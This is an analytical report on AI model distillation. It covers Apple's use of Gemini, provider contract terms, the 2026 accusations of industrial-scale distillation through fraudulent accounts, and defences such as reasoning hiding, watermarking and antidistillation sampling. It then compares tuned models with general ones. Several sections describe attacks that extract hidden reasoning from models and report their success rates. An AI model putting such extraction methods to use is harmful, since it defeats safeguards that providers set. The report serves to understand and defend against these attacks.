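These internal values normally stay on the machine that runs the model, unlike the model's written reasoning, which an API can return as text. A company that wants to train on the internal values therefore needs the weights or the operator's cooperation. Apple appears to have had that kind of access to Gemini.

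### What Apple and Google agreed

Google and Apple announced on 12 January 2026 that, under a multi-year collaboration, the next Apple Foundation Models, which power Siri and other Apple features, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). The models would still run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests on servers without storing them or letting anyone read them. The joint statement didn't mention distillation or access to weights, and the companies didn't disclose a price. Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple*, cite an earlier Bloomberg report of about $1 billion a year and add that the partnership isn't exclusive.

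In March, The Information reported that Apple could distill Google's Gemini into smaller models. According to the passages in 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes*, a person with direct knowledge of the deal said Apple had "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities". Apple could use this access to produce smaller models, including some that fit on its devices. These models could imitate Gemini's internal computations as well as its answers. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* adds, from the same report, that Apple could collect Gemini's written reasoning as training data and edit Gemini itself. Google had tuned Gemini for chatbots and coding, which didn't always suit Siri.

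The quoted sentence most naturally refers to Apple's data centres, and The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* interprets it that way, but the MacRumors version could also mean Google's. Even if Apple has a copy in its own data centres, it may not be able to read the file, because Google can supply Gemini to customers in encrypted form. But if Apple can edit the model and train on its internal values, it has far more access than an API customer, wherever the machines are.

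### What Apple has shipped

Apple announced five new models on 8 June 2026. Apple says the smallest, AFM 3 Core, has three billion weights and runs on Apple devices. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion weights but uses only one to four billion at a time. Two more models, one for general requests and one for images, run on Apple's chips in the cloud. The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

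At a press talk that day, Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, confirmed part of the earlier report. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes him as saying that Apple trained the four models for its own chips on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, and that they were then "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Training on a teacher's outputs is distillation, though he didn't use the word in that quotation. MacRumors called Google's contribution "distillation-based", and *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) later mistakenly attributed the phrase to Subramanya.

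"Outputs" could mean answers, written reasoning or probabilities. It probably doesn't cover internal values, so that part of The Information's report remains unconfirmed. Apple's written accounts are even vaguer. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* refers to "the technologies behind" Gemini, and the announcement of the models mentions collaboration with Google but not Gemini or distillation.

It is also unclear whether any of the models started from Gemini's weights. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reports that Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told reporters that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers. That doesn't rule out a version of Gemini made for Apple. Apple also says that all its new models shared "a common initial foundation" but doesn't say where the foundation came from. This is least clear for AFM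 3 Cloud Pro, since Subramanya's remark about Gemini's outputs covered only the other four models. AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models don't contain a drop of Gemini* (2026) calls the result pure Apple technology, but these statements don't establish that.

Apple released the new Siri with iOS 27 and macOS 27 in September 2026, as HotHardware's *Apple Releases iOS 27 And macOS 27 Golden Gate* reports. In Apple's own tests, human graders preferred AFM 3 Core to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of text prompts and the predecessor on 23.3%. The figures for AFM 3 Cloud were 64.7% and 8.7%. Apple changed the designs, data and reinforcement learning at the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from Gemini. The tests also don't compare any student with its teacher, so no public measurement supports The Information's claim that such students roughly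 match Gemini.

If the agreement ended, the four models for Apple's chips could technically keep running, because each has its own weights and doesn't need Gemini to answer a request. Whether Apple would still have the right to use them depends on a contract that neither company has published. AFM 3 Cloud Pro would need new machines outside Google's cloud. To distil a better generation, Apple would still need access to Gemini or to another teacher at least as good.

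## How providers forbid, detect and hinder distillation

Apple trains its models on Gemini's outputs with Google's agreement. But most customers use a provider's model on standard terms, which usually forbid training a competing model on its answers. Providers also try to catch customers who do so anyway, and to make the answers less useful for training.

### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both let business customers own the outputs they pay for but, as with weights, ownership doesn't settle what customers may do with them. In November 2026, Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop rival models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic has similar restrictions.

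Providers revise their terms often, so a customer should check the version attached to its own contract. In 2025, the main clauses were these:

- OpenAI's business customers could not use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. They could, however, train models meant mainly to classify or organise data, as long as they didn't distribute or sell them. They could also fine-tune the models that OpenAI itself offered for tuning.
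- Anthropic's commercial customers could not use its services to build a competing product, or to train competing AI models, without its express approval.
- Google's customers could not use the Gemini API to develop models that compete with it.
- Microsoft's consumer terms were the broadest. Users could not use its AI services, or data from them, to create, train or improve any other AI service. Business customers on Azure sign separate terms, and other providers' models there can carry extra conditions.

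Suppose the airline uses a hosted model to label 100,000 old repair reports, then trains a small classifier on the labels for its own staff. OpenAI's exception for classifiers covers this. Anthropic's and Google's terms forbid it only if the classifier competes with Claude or Gemini, and a tool that sorts one airline's repair reports hardly does. If the airline later sells the classifier to other airlines, it loses OpenAI's exception. It wouldn't automatically be in breach, because OpenAI bans only competing models, but it would have to argue that the classifier doesn't compete.

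A start-up that sells a general assistant trained on a provider's answers has no such argument. Providers wrote the clauses with this kind of customer in mind.

The hardest case is a company that has logged a hosted model's answers for two years and now wants to tune an open-weight model on them to stop paying for the hosted one. If the new model writes explanations as well as labels, it is no longer mainly a classifier, so an exception for classifiers doesn't cover it. OpenAI's exception for fine-tuning doesn't cover it either, because the open-weight model isn't part of OpenAI's tuning service. That exception will be of little use once the service closes in January 2027. It is unclear whether a private replacement "competes" with the hosted service, because the company doesn't sell the new model but the provider still loses a customer.

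An airline in this position should ask for written permission or use an open-weight model as the teacher. DeepSeek expressly allows distillation from R1, and the Apache 2.0 license sets no conditions on a model's outputs.

| Terms, 2025 versions | Internal classifier | Rival assistant for sale | Open model tuned on logged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Allowed, if not distributed or sold | Forbidden | Unclear |
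| Anthropic, commercial | Probably allowed | Forbidden without approval | Unclear |
| Google, Gemini API | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Microsoft, consumer | Forbidden, if the classifier counts as an AI service | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models. According to The News, OpenAI also claimed in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

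Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic said they mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, and that DeepSeek had also used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much larger figures.

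| Company | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new total |

In the September report, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had measured, with over 151 million exchanges.

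Even 150,000 good exchanges, DeepSeek's figure for February, could make up a useful part of a training set. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to train the small models it distilled from R1. But a count of exchanges doesn't show how many were used in training or how much the student model learned from them.

Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some requests from customers of their hosted models to Claude and returned Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and some customers' requests contained internal code and working passwords. If this is true, a company that thought it was using Kimi was sending its data to a provider with which it had no contract. An airline that ran Kimi's weights on its own servers would not have had this problem.

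At the end of September, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of trying to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to Moonshot but wasn't sure that one actor was behind all of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI did not disclose how often the attempts worked or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

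None of the three companies had responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported them. In July, Moonshot denied making its new Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations altogether. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the ministry also defended distillation as common practice in both countries.

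### What outsiders could check

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, account details and other technical records. It matched some of the data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests to MiniMax's public product plans. Outsiders can't test either match because they can't see Anthropic's logs. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot lend Anthropic's claims some support, but OpenAI also competes with those companies.

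In early July, independent security researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attacks no longer worked after the providers had acknowledged the researchers' report. Their work confirms that the weakness existed but doesn't show who else had exploited it.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusations in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. But it contains at least one error. It lists twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published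 for anyone to use. The agencies may have better evidence that they can't publish, but the advisory alone is weak proof of who copied which model.

The best outside evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that distillation from American models has spread from research into Chinese industry. In one case described by Mediafax, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used those to train a Qwen model. The evidence shows that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and often publish papers about it, but it doesn't confirm the secret campaigns or their size.

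### Checking accounts and watching traffic

Anthropic has tightened identity checks for the education, security research and start-up programmes that fraudsters most often abused. It can also ask for proof of who owns a suspicious account, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. An established airline could easily pass such a check, but a student or a very small company might find it harder.

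Providers also look for unusual traffic. One request for a careful data analysis is ordinary, but tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. The airline's 100,000 repair reports would also produce many nearly identical requests, although they would come from one account in its own name. The American agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, as the airline would if it labelled its archive in the first week. The airline would therefore be sensible to tell the provider beforehand.

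If distillers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 950 distillers' accounts and 4,995 others, so about 84% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. The provider would need further checks before banning anyone.

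Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation. Anthropic's reports give no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how many honest customers its controls affect. OpenAI and Anthropic share warning signs with other companies, which helps them find campaigns that use several providers. This sharing could also spread one provider's mistake to others.

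### Hiding the reasoning and the probabilities

A teacher's written reasoning is especially useful to a student, so providers increasingly hide it. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, and OpenAI returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports an internal test of the company's defences against automated attackers. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

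These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models. Even a low success rate can give someone who keeps trying a lot of material. If the 0.2% rate held across all requests, a million requests would yield 2,000 successes, unless the provider blocked the accounts first.

How much hiding the reasoning limits what a student model learns is less clear. OpenAI trained copies of a student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy's training data included the exact reasoning, while another's included only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after supervised fine-tuning. After further training, it did better only when the models could use the most computation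 tested, and the other copy did better with less. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The result also suggests that a developer can make up much of the difference with more training.

These protections also disadvantage honest customers. If the airline wants to know why the model filed a leak under hydraulics, a summary of its reasoning may leave out the step that went wrong. Developers also have less freedom to edit a conversation. ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* explains that if a developer changes an earlier message, OpenAI's API discards the protected reasoning that followed it. A harness that shortens old messages to save money could therefore lose reasoning the model would have used later. Anthropic restricts similar edits for new API accounts from Claude Fable 5.1 onwards.

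Providers can also withhold the probabilities of tokens other than the one the model outputs. OpenAI has long limited API customers to the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and its first reasoning models returned none. These limits make it harder to train a student to match the teacher's probabilities, but the airline may want them to identify uncertain answers. If the model gives "landing gear" 0.51 and "hydraulics" 0.47, a mechanic should probably look at the report. Without the probabilities, the airline would have to pay to ask the same question repeatedly to estimate them.

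### Marking and altering the answers

A provider can add a statistical watermark to its model's text. In a common method, the software uses a secret key to pick half of the vocabulary at each position and makes those tokens slightly more likely. An unwatermarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 of the favoured ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 would be more than four standard deviations above average, which is very unlikely by chance.

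A student trained on marked text can pick up the same preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected this even when only 5% of the training text carried the mark, with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000. Marking seems to make answers little worse for ordinary users. When Google tested its watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. However, a mark can provide evidence only after someone has trained the student, and a label of one or two words is too short to carry a mark.

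Altered answers are meant to spoil the training itself. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed how a teacher chooses its tokens so that its reasoning would remain useful to a reader but teach a student badly. At a temperature of 1, the new probability of each token t is proportional to

p(t) · exp(λΔ(t))

Here p(t) is the teacher's normal probability, Δ(t) estimates how much harm a student would suffer from training on that token, and λ sets the strength of the change. The provider doesn't know who the student is, so it makes the estimate with a small substitute model:

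Δ(t) ≈ [log q(t; θ + εg) − log q(t; θ)] / ε

The substitute has weights θ and gives token t the probability q. Its errors on a chosen task increase most when its weights change slightly in the direction g. If a token becomes more likely as the substitute gets worse, training on that token should push a student in the same bad direction.

Suppose the teacher could continue its reasoning with "so" (0.60), "since" (0.38) or a word that begins a false statement (0.02), and λΔ is −0.5, +0.5 and 0 respectively. The new probabilities are about 0.36, 0.62 and 0.02. The teacher is now more likely to write "since" than "so", but no more likely to write the false statement.

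In tests on maths problems with small open-weight models, student models learned much less from the altered reasoning than from ordinary reasoning by a teacher of similar accuracy. A stronger setting hindered the student models' learning more but also made the teacher less accurate, so honest users would get worse answers.

The American agencies recommend that providers subtly alter answers, but only for suspected distillers. That spares most customers, but an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. For an airline, a silently altered repair label is much worse than a refusal, because its staff would notice a refusal. Anthropic has said it is developing ways to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. An airline that uses a model for safety-related work should ask for a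 contractual promise that the provider will block a suspicious account and never degrade its answers without telling the airline.

### Learning or taking

In July 2026, Microsoft led an open letter on open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which defended distillation as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. They included Google, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), but not Anthropic.

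The two sides agree more than their language suggests. The signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns" and want targeted rules instead of broad restrictions. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and points out that AI companies routinely distil their own models. The Trump administration takes much the same view. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, praises legitimate distillation and condemns covert, industrial-scale copying.

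Few people would defend using stolen credit cards or fake accounts, but it is harder to judge a customer that uses its real name, pays its bills and breaks only the clause on competing models. A provider can argue that the customer agreed to the clause, and that fewer companies will pay for expensive research if a rival can cheaply copy the results. But a textbook publisher can't stop readers from using what they learned to write a better one, and providers trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's text, often without permission. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* notes that who owns the data in AI systems is itself a difficult question.

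Providers have a stronger case against distilling hidden reasoning, which they never offered to sell, than against distilling answers a customer has bought. Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that distilled models are dangerous because they can gain a teacher's skills without its safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to a student model trained with permission if its developer adds no safeguards.

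### Microsoft's "zero distillation" claim

In June, seven weeks before the open letter, Microsoft AI promoted MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, as trained with "zero distillation" and on clean, commercially licensed data. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Targets Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* interprets this as an appeal to companies worried about copyright and the source of training data. Defending other companies' right to distil is consistent with selling a model that avoids the legal risk, but the "zero distillation" claim needs careful reading.

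Microsoft most likely means that it didn't deliberately train MAI-Thinking-1 on a teacher's outputs. The claim can't easily mean that the model never saw another model's text, because recent web pages contain a lot of it. Nor does the claim cover all of Microsoft's models, since the company distilled its Phi family from OpenAI's. Outsiders can't confirm even the narrow reading without the training data. If the airline tunes an MAI model on answers from GPT or Claude, the resulting model is partly distilled, whatever Microsoft did. A buyer that cares about the claim should have it written into the contract, with compensation if it turns out to be false.

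### The law and the US government

Distillation itself is not illegal, as The Straits Times notes, so providers rely mainly on their contracts, which bind only the companies that agree to them. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data sellers. Such a buyer may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes bought conversations as a harder problem than direct attacks.

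As with weights, copyright probably gives providers little protection for outputs, which they usually let customers own anyway. Trade secret law might protect hidden reasoning, but it is poorly suited to protecting answers that a provider sells to the public. Fraud and the use of stolen credit cards to open accounts are crimes whatever the accounts are used for.

The US government has mostly issued warnings. On 23 April, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mainly in China of deliberate campaigns to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported Kratsios' claim that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi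 K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't settle whether that claim is true. It says one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos class of models, but most of the requests Moonshot relayed in the ten-day period went to Opus, a different model.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. American officials also raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation in mid-November, the department referred to earlier statements by administration officials, including Bessent. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that American countermeasures can stop distillation.

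Sanctions could also affect companies that took no part in the copying. If the United States sanctioned Moonshot, an American airline that had built on Kimi K3 might have to stop paying Moonshot for hosting or support. The weights on the airline's own servers would keep working, but the wording of the order would determine whether it could lawfully use them.

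## Whether a tuned model beats a newer general one

An airline that has the right to train a model may not need to. While it labels examples and builds a grader, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep releasing general models, and one of these, with only a good prompt, may file repair reports better than the tuned model.

### The two positions

Microsoft wants companies to tune models. *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place*, from the analyst firm Constellation Research, quotes Nadella telling companies in June to move from "consuming a frontier model" to taking part in the work, with their own private tests. The firm thinks the pitch is well timed because companies worry about token costs and about depending on OpenAI or Anthropic. Suleyman told Reuters, in an interview carried in The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic*,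 that building models separately for each domain keeps costs low while matching rivals.

The technical argument for a tuned model is that a general model uses much of its capacity for things a filing tool never needs, such as chemistry, poetry and Portuguese. A small model can put a larger share of its capacity into one job, and training can teach it house rules that aren't on the public web.

OpenAI took the opposite position when it closed its tuning service, arguing that newer models follow instructions well enough that prompting is sufficient. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had already argued more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge of a particular field.

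*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares o1-ioi, a version of OpenAI's o1 model trained further for an international programming olympiad, with o3, a later general model. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points using a hand-designed procedure for choosing which programs to submit. Without that procedure, o3 scored 396, enough for a gold medal. But OpenAI sells general models, so it has an interest in this result, and o3's training also included plenty of programming. A general model is less likely to catch up with a tuned model on a skill that its provider never trains, such as applying one airline's filing rules.

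### What Microsoft's customers report

Microsoft AI promotes tuning with results from four named customers.

| Customer and job | Reported result | Compared with | Missing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 5G network analysis | Better on held-out tests, at one-fiftieth of the cost | GPT-6.1 Sol | Both scores |
| Woven by Toyota, fixes for MISRA violations | Ready to merge in 44% of cases where other models' fixes needed human rework, at under a tenth of the cost | Unnamed frontier models that Woven uses | Performance on all other cases |
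| Alaska Airlines, classifying aircraft reports | 91% accuracy, at "a fraction of the cost" | GPT-6.1 Sol | Sol's accuracy |
| Optimizely, code for A/B tests | From 66.1 to 83.6 on Mark-Bench, at about one-fifteenth of the cost per successful result | The untuned model for the gain; GPT-6.1 Sol for the cost | Sol's score |

Microsoft AI gives no test sizes, prompts or outside checks for any of these results. Someone at each company presumably saw the full figures before the company agreed to be quoted, so the claims are some evidence. But the seller chose which customers to quote, and wouldn't have chosen one whose tuned model did worse than Sol.

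Optimizely's claim is the most informative because it includes a score from before tuning. If Mark-Bench is a percentage of tasks passed, tuning cut failures from 33.9% to 16.4%, or by about half. Cost per successful result is also a sensible measure, since it includes the cost of a cheap model's failed attempts. The untuned score of 66.1 could still be too low a baseline. If Optimizely gave the untuned model a short prompt that left out the company's coding rules, a better prompt might have produced part of the gain without tuning.

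Woven's 44% is easy to misread. It isn't a success rate on all MISRA fixes, because Woven counted only cases that its existing models had got wrong. Suppose those models handle 1,000 violations and get 800 right. The tuned model then fixes 44% of the other 200, which is 88. To match the old models overall, it would also have to get 712 of the 800 easier cases right, or 89%. Woven doesn't report that figure. The claim does support using the tuned model as a second attempt whenever a reviewer rejects a fix, which in this example would raise the total from 800 to 888. (A second attempt by one of the old models would probably rescue some of the 200 as well.)

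The Alaska Airlines comparison doesn't include Sol's accuracy, so "beating" it could mean 91% against 90% or 91% against 70%. The precision of the 91% figure also depends on how many reports the airline tested. With 100 reports, the 95% interval would run from about 84% to 95%, and with 5,000 it would run from about 90% to 92%.

AT&T uses its tuned Code 2 Flash for standard network analysis. For more complex workflows, it cites the larger Code 2 and claims only "frontier performance" at a lower price, not that the model beat Sol. This division by difficulty fits the usual limits of small models.

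GPT-6.1 Sol was a recent comparison model, but not OpenAI's strongest. Microsoft's model catalogue entry, *gpt-6.1-sol*, calls it an "efficient frontier reasoning model" and dates the version to 29 September 2026. The model has several settings for how much it reasons before answering, and the customer claims don't specify which one the customers used. A successor was already on its way when Microsoft published the claims. Exame's *Microsoft lança IA própria para programar e disputa preço com OpenAI* (2026) reports that Nadella announced GPT-6.2 for Foundry at the same event.

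### The models before tuning

Part of any tuned model's advantage may come from its base model. According to IlSoftware.it's *MAI Code 2 e Flash*, Microsoft reports an average of 61% on programming tests for the untuned Code 2 Flash, against 55.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 53.9% for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. A customer that moves from one of those to a tuned Flash changes the base model as well as adding tuning, so it has to test the untuned Flash too to find out what the tuning did.

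Microsoft's claims for the larger Code 2 show how much an average can hide. Microsoft claims 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, gives the scores behind this:

| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% |
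| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Code 2 reached only 75% of Opus's score on SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov associates with complex work across a whole code repository. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) describes both models as built for everyday enterprise coding, and Exame adds that Microsoft excludes scientific research and very long autonomous jobs. The Indian Express points out that a model optimised for everyday coding will be worse at advanced maths.

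Exame reports that Microsoft ran three of the four evaluations on its own platform and took the fourth from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. As of 19 November, Artificial Analysis hadn't listed Code 2, so outsiders had yet to confirm the overall result.

The price comparison will also soon be out of date. Code 2 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens until 17 May 2027, after which both prices double. Aleinikov reports an average of $0.309 per test task at the promotional price, against $6.306 for Opus, so the doubling will raise Code 2's cost from about 5% of Opus's to about 10%. The change matters more in the comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol, because "40% of the price" becomes 80% if Sol's price stays the same.

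Whether the cheaper model saves money depends on what a failure costs. Opus costs about $6 more per task and fails 2.1 percentage points less often on average, so it is worth the extra only if a failed task costs the company more than about $286. On SWE-Atlas the gap is 14.4 points, and Opus becomes the better buy once a failure costs about $42, less than an hour of a programmer's time in many countries. (This uses the average cost per task for both calculations, and SWE-Atlas tasks may cost more.)

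Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes giving a small coding model further reinforcement learning in an Excel environment. Based on user feedback, Microsoft rates the tuned model roughly on par with GPT-5.6. User feedback helps identify an annoying model, but users can't report wrong formulas they haven't noticed.

The Decoder was unconvinced in July, noting that GPT-5.6 came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and that Microsoft hadn't specified which one it had used or at what reasoning setting. In independent benchmarks at the time, MAI models scored well behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, at about the level of DeepSeek V3.2. The Decoder concluded that Copilot's customers were getting weaker AI at the same price while Microsoft kept the savings. That criticism predates Code 2, but the question of who benefits when a model is cheaper to run applies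 to any tuned model.

Microsoft's own releases give the other side some support. Microsoft launched MAI-Code-1-Flash in June 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* then announced a stronger successor that was a quarter of the price and used 25% fewer tokens per task, and Code 2 Flash followed in November. A customer that tuned the June model would have seen Microsoft replace its base twice in under six months. A tuned model that beats a rival's general model can still lose to a better base from the same provider.

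### Independent comparisons

The best-known early case is BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights that Bloomberg introduced in March 2023 and trained from scratch on a mixture of general text and its own financial archive. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared its published results with GPT-4's. On questions that required calculations from financial reports, BloombergGPT scored about 43% and GPT-4 more than 65%. But a small model trained only to pick out names in financial documents did that job much better than GPT-4. Few companies would train a model from scratch today, but later studies have also found that general models do better at reasoning and specialized models at narrow extraction.

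Qingyu Chen and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned and general models on 12 biomedical benchmarks covering six kinds of task in a peer-reviewed *Nature Communications* study, *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*. On most of them, older and much smaller language models fine-tuned separately for each task beat general models given only a prompt or a few examples, especially at extracting facts from text. GPT-4 did better at answering medical questions, where it could draw on broad knowledge and reasoning. Filing repair reports is much more like extracting facts from text than answering medical questions.

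Training can appear to improve a model when the general model it is compared with has a weak prompt. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared medical models with the general models they came from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. When the language models answered medical questions with three examples in the prompt, the medical version was better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2%, and statistically indistinguishable in the rest. Using one prompt for both, chosen to suit the medical model, made medical training look more useful than it was.

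These medical models had mostly learned from large collections of medical text, not from labelled examples of one company's decisions, so the result is weak evidence about whether an airline can teach a model its filing rules. It is very relevant to claims like Optimizely's, though, because Microsoft AI doesn't mention how anyone prompted the comparison models.

Automatic prompt writing further strengthens the case for an untuned model. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model reads records of its own attempts, including the failures, and proposes better instructions. The software tests the new prompts and keeps those that do best on different examples. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this beat reinforcement learning with GRPO by 10% on average, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. Each attempt is more useful because the model can read an explanation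 of what went wrong, not just a score. Four tasks is a small sample, and some of the researchers also develop prompt-optimisation software, so they have an interest in the result. Still, an airline could try the method in a few days, and the resulting prompt would be readable text that it could use with another model.

All of these studies used models older than those in Microsoft's claims. Both general models and the small models that customers tune have improved since, so the studies are a better guide to which tasks suit tuning than to which model would do better today. Tuning works well for narrow jobs with many examples and a fixed set of answers. The strongest general model is usually better for work that requires broad knowledge or long reasoning. A customer can send each type of request to whichever model handles it better.

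### How far behind an open-weight base starts

A customer that tunes an open-weight model usually starts with a weaker model than the best closed one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

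Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and a gap in months doesn't translate directly into a difference in accuracy on one job. For the airline, a base model six months behind at programming and maths may be just as good at reading a mechanic's note. The gap would matter much more to a company building a coding agent, because that work uses nearly everything a frontier model can do.

Unpublished weights aren't necessarily better than public ones. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's MAI models in July 2026 were roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model available since December. A company that accepts tighter terms to license unpublished weights should check that they give it a better base than public ones would.

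### What a tuned model would cost the airline

Suppose the airline files 100,000 reports a month, and each takes a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 50. Aleinikov lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a general model, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, one report costs $0.00375, and the monthly API bill is $375.

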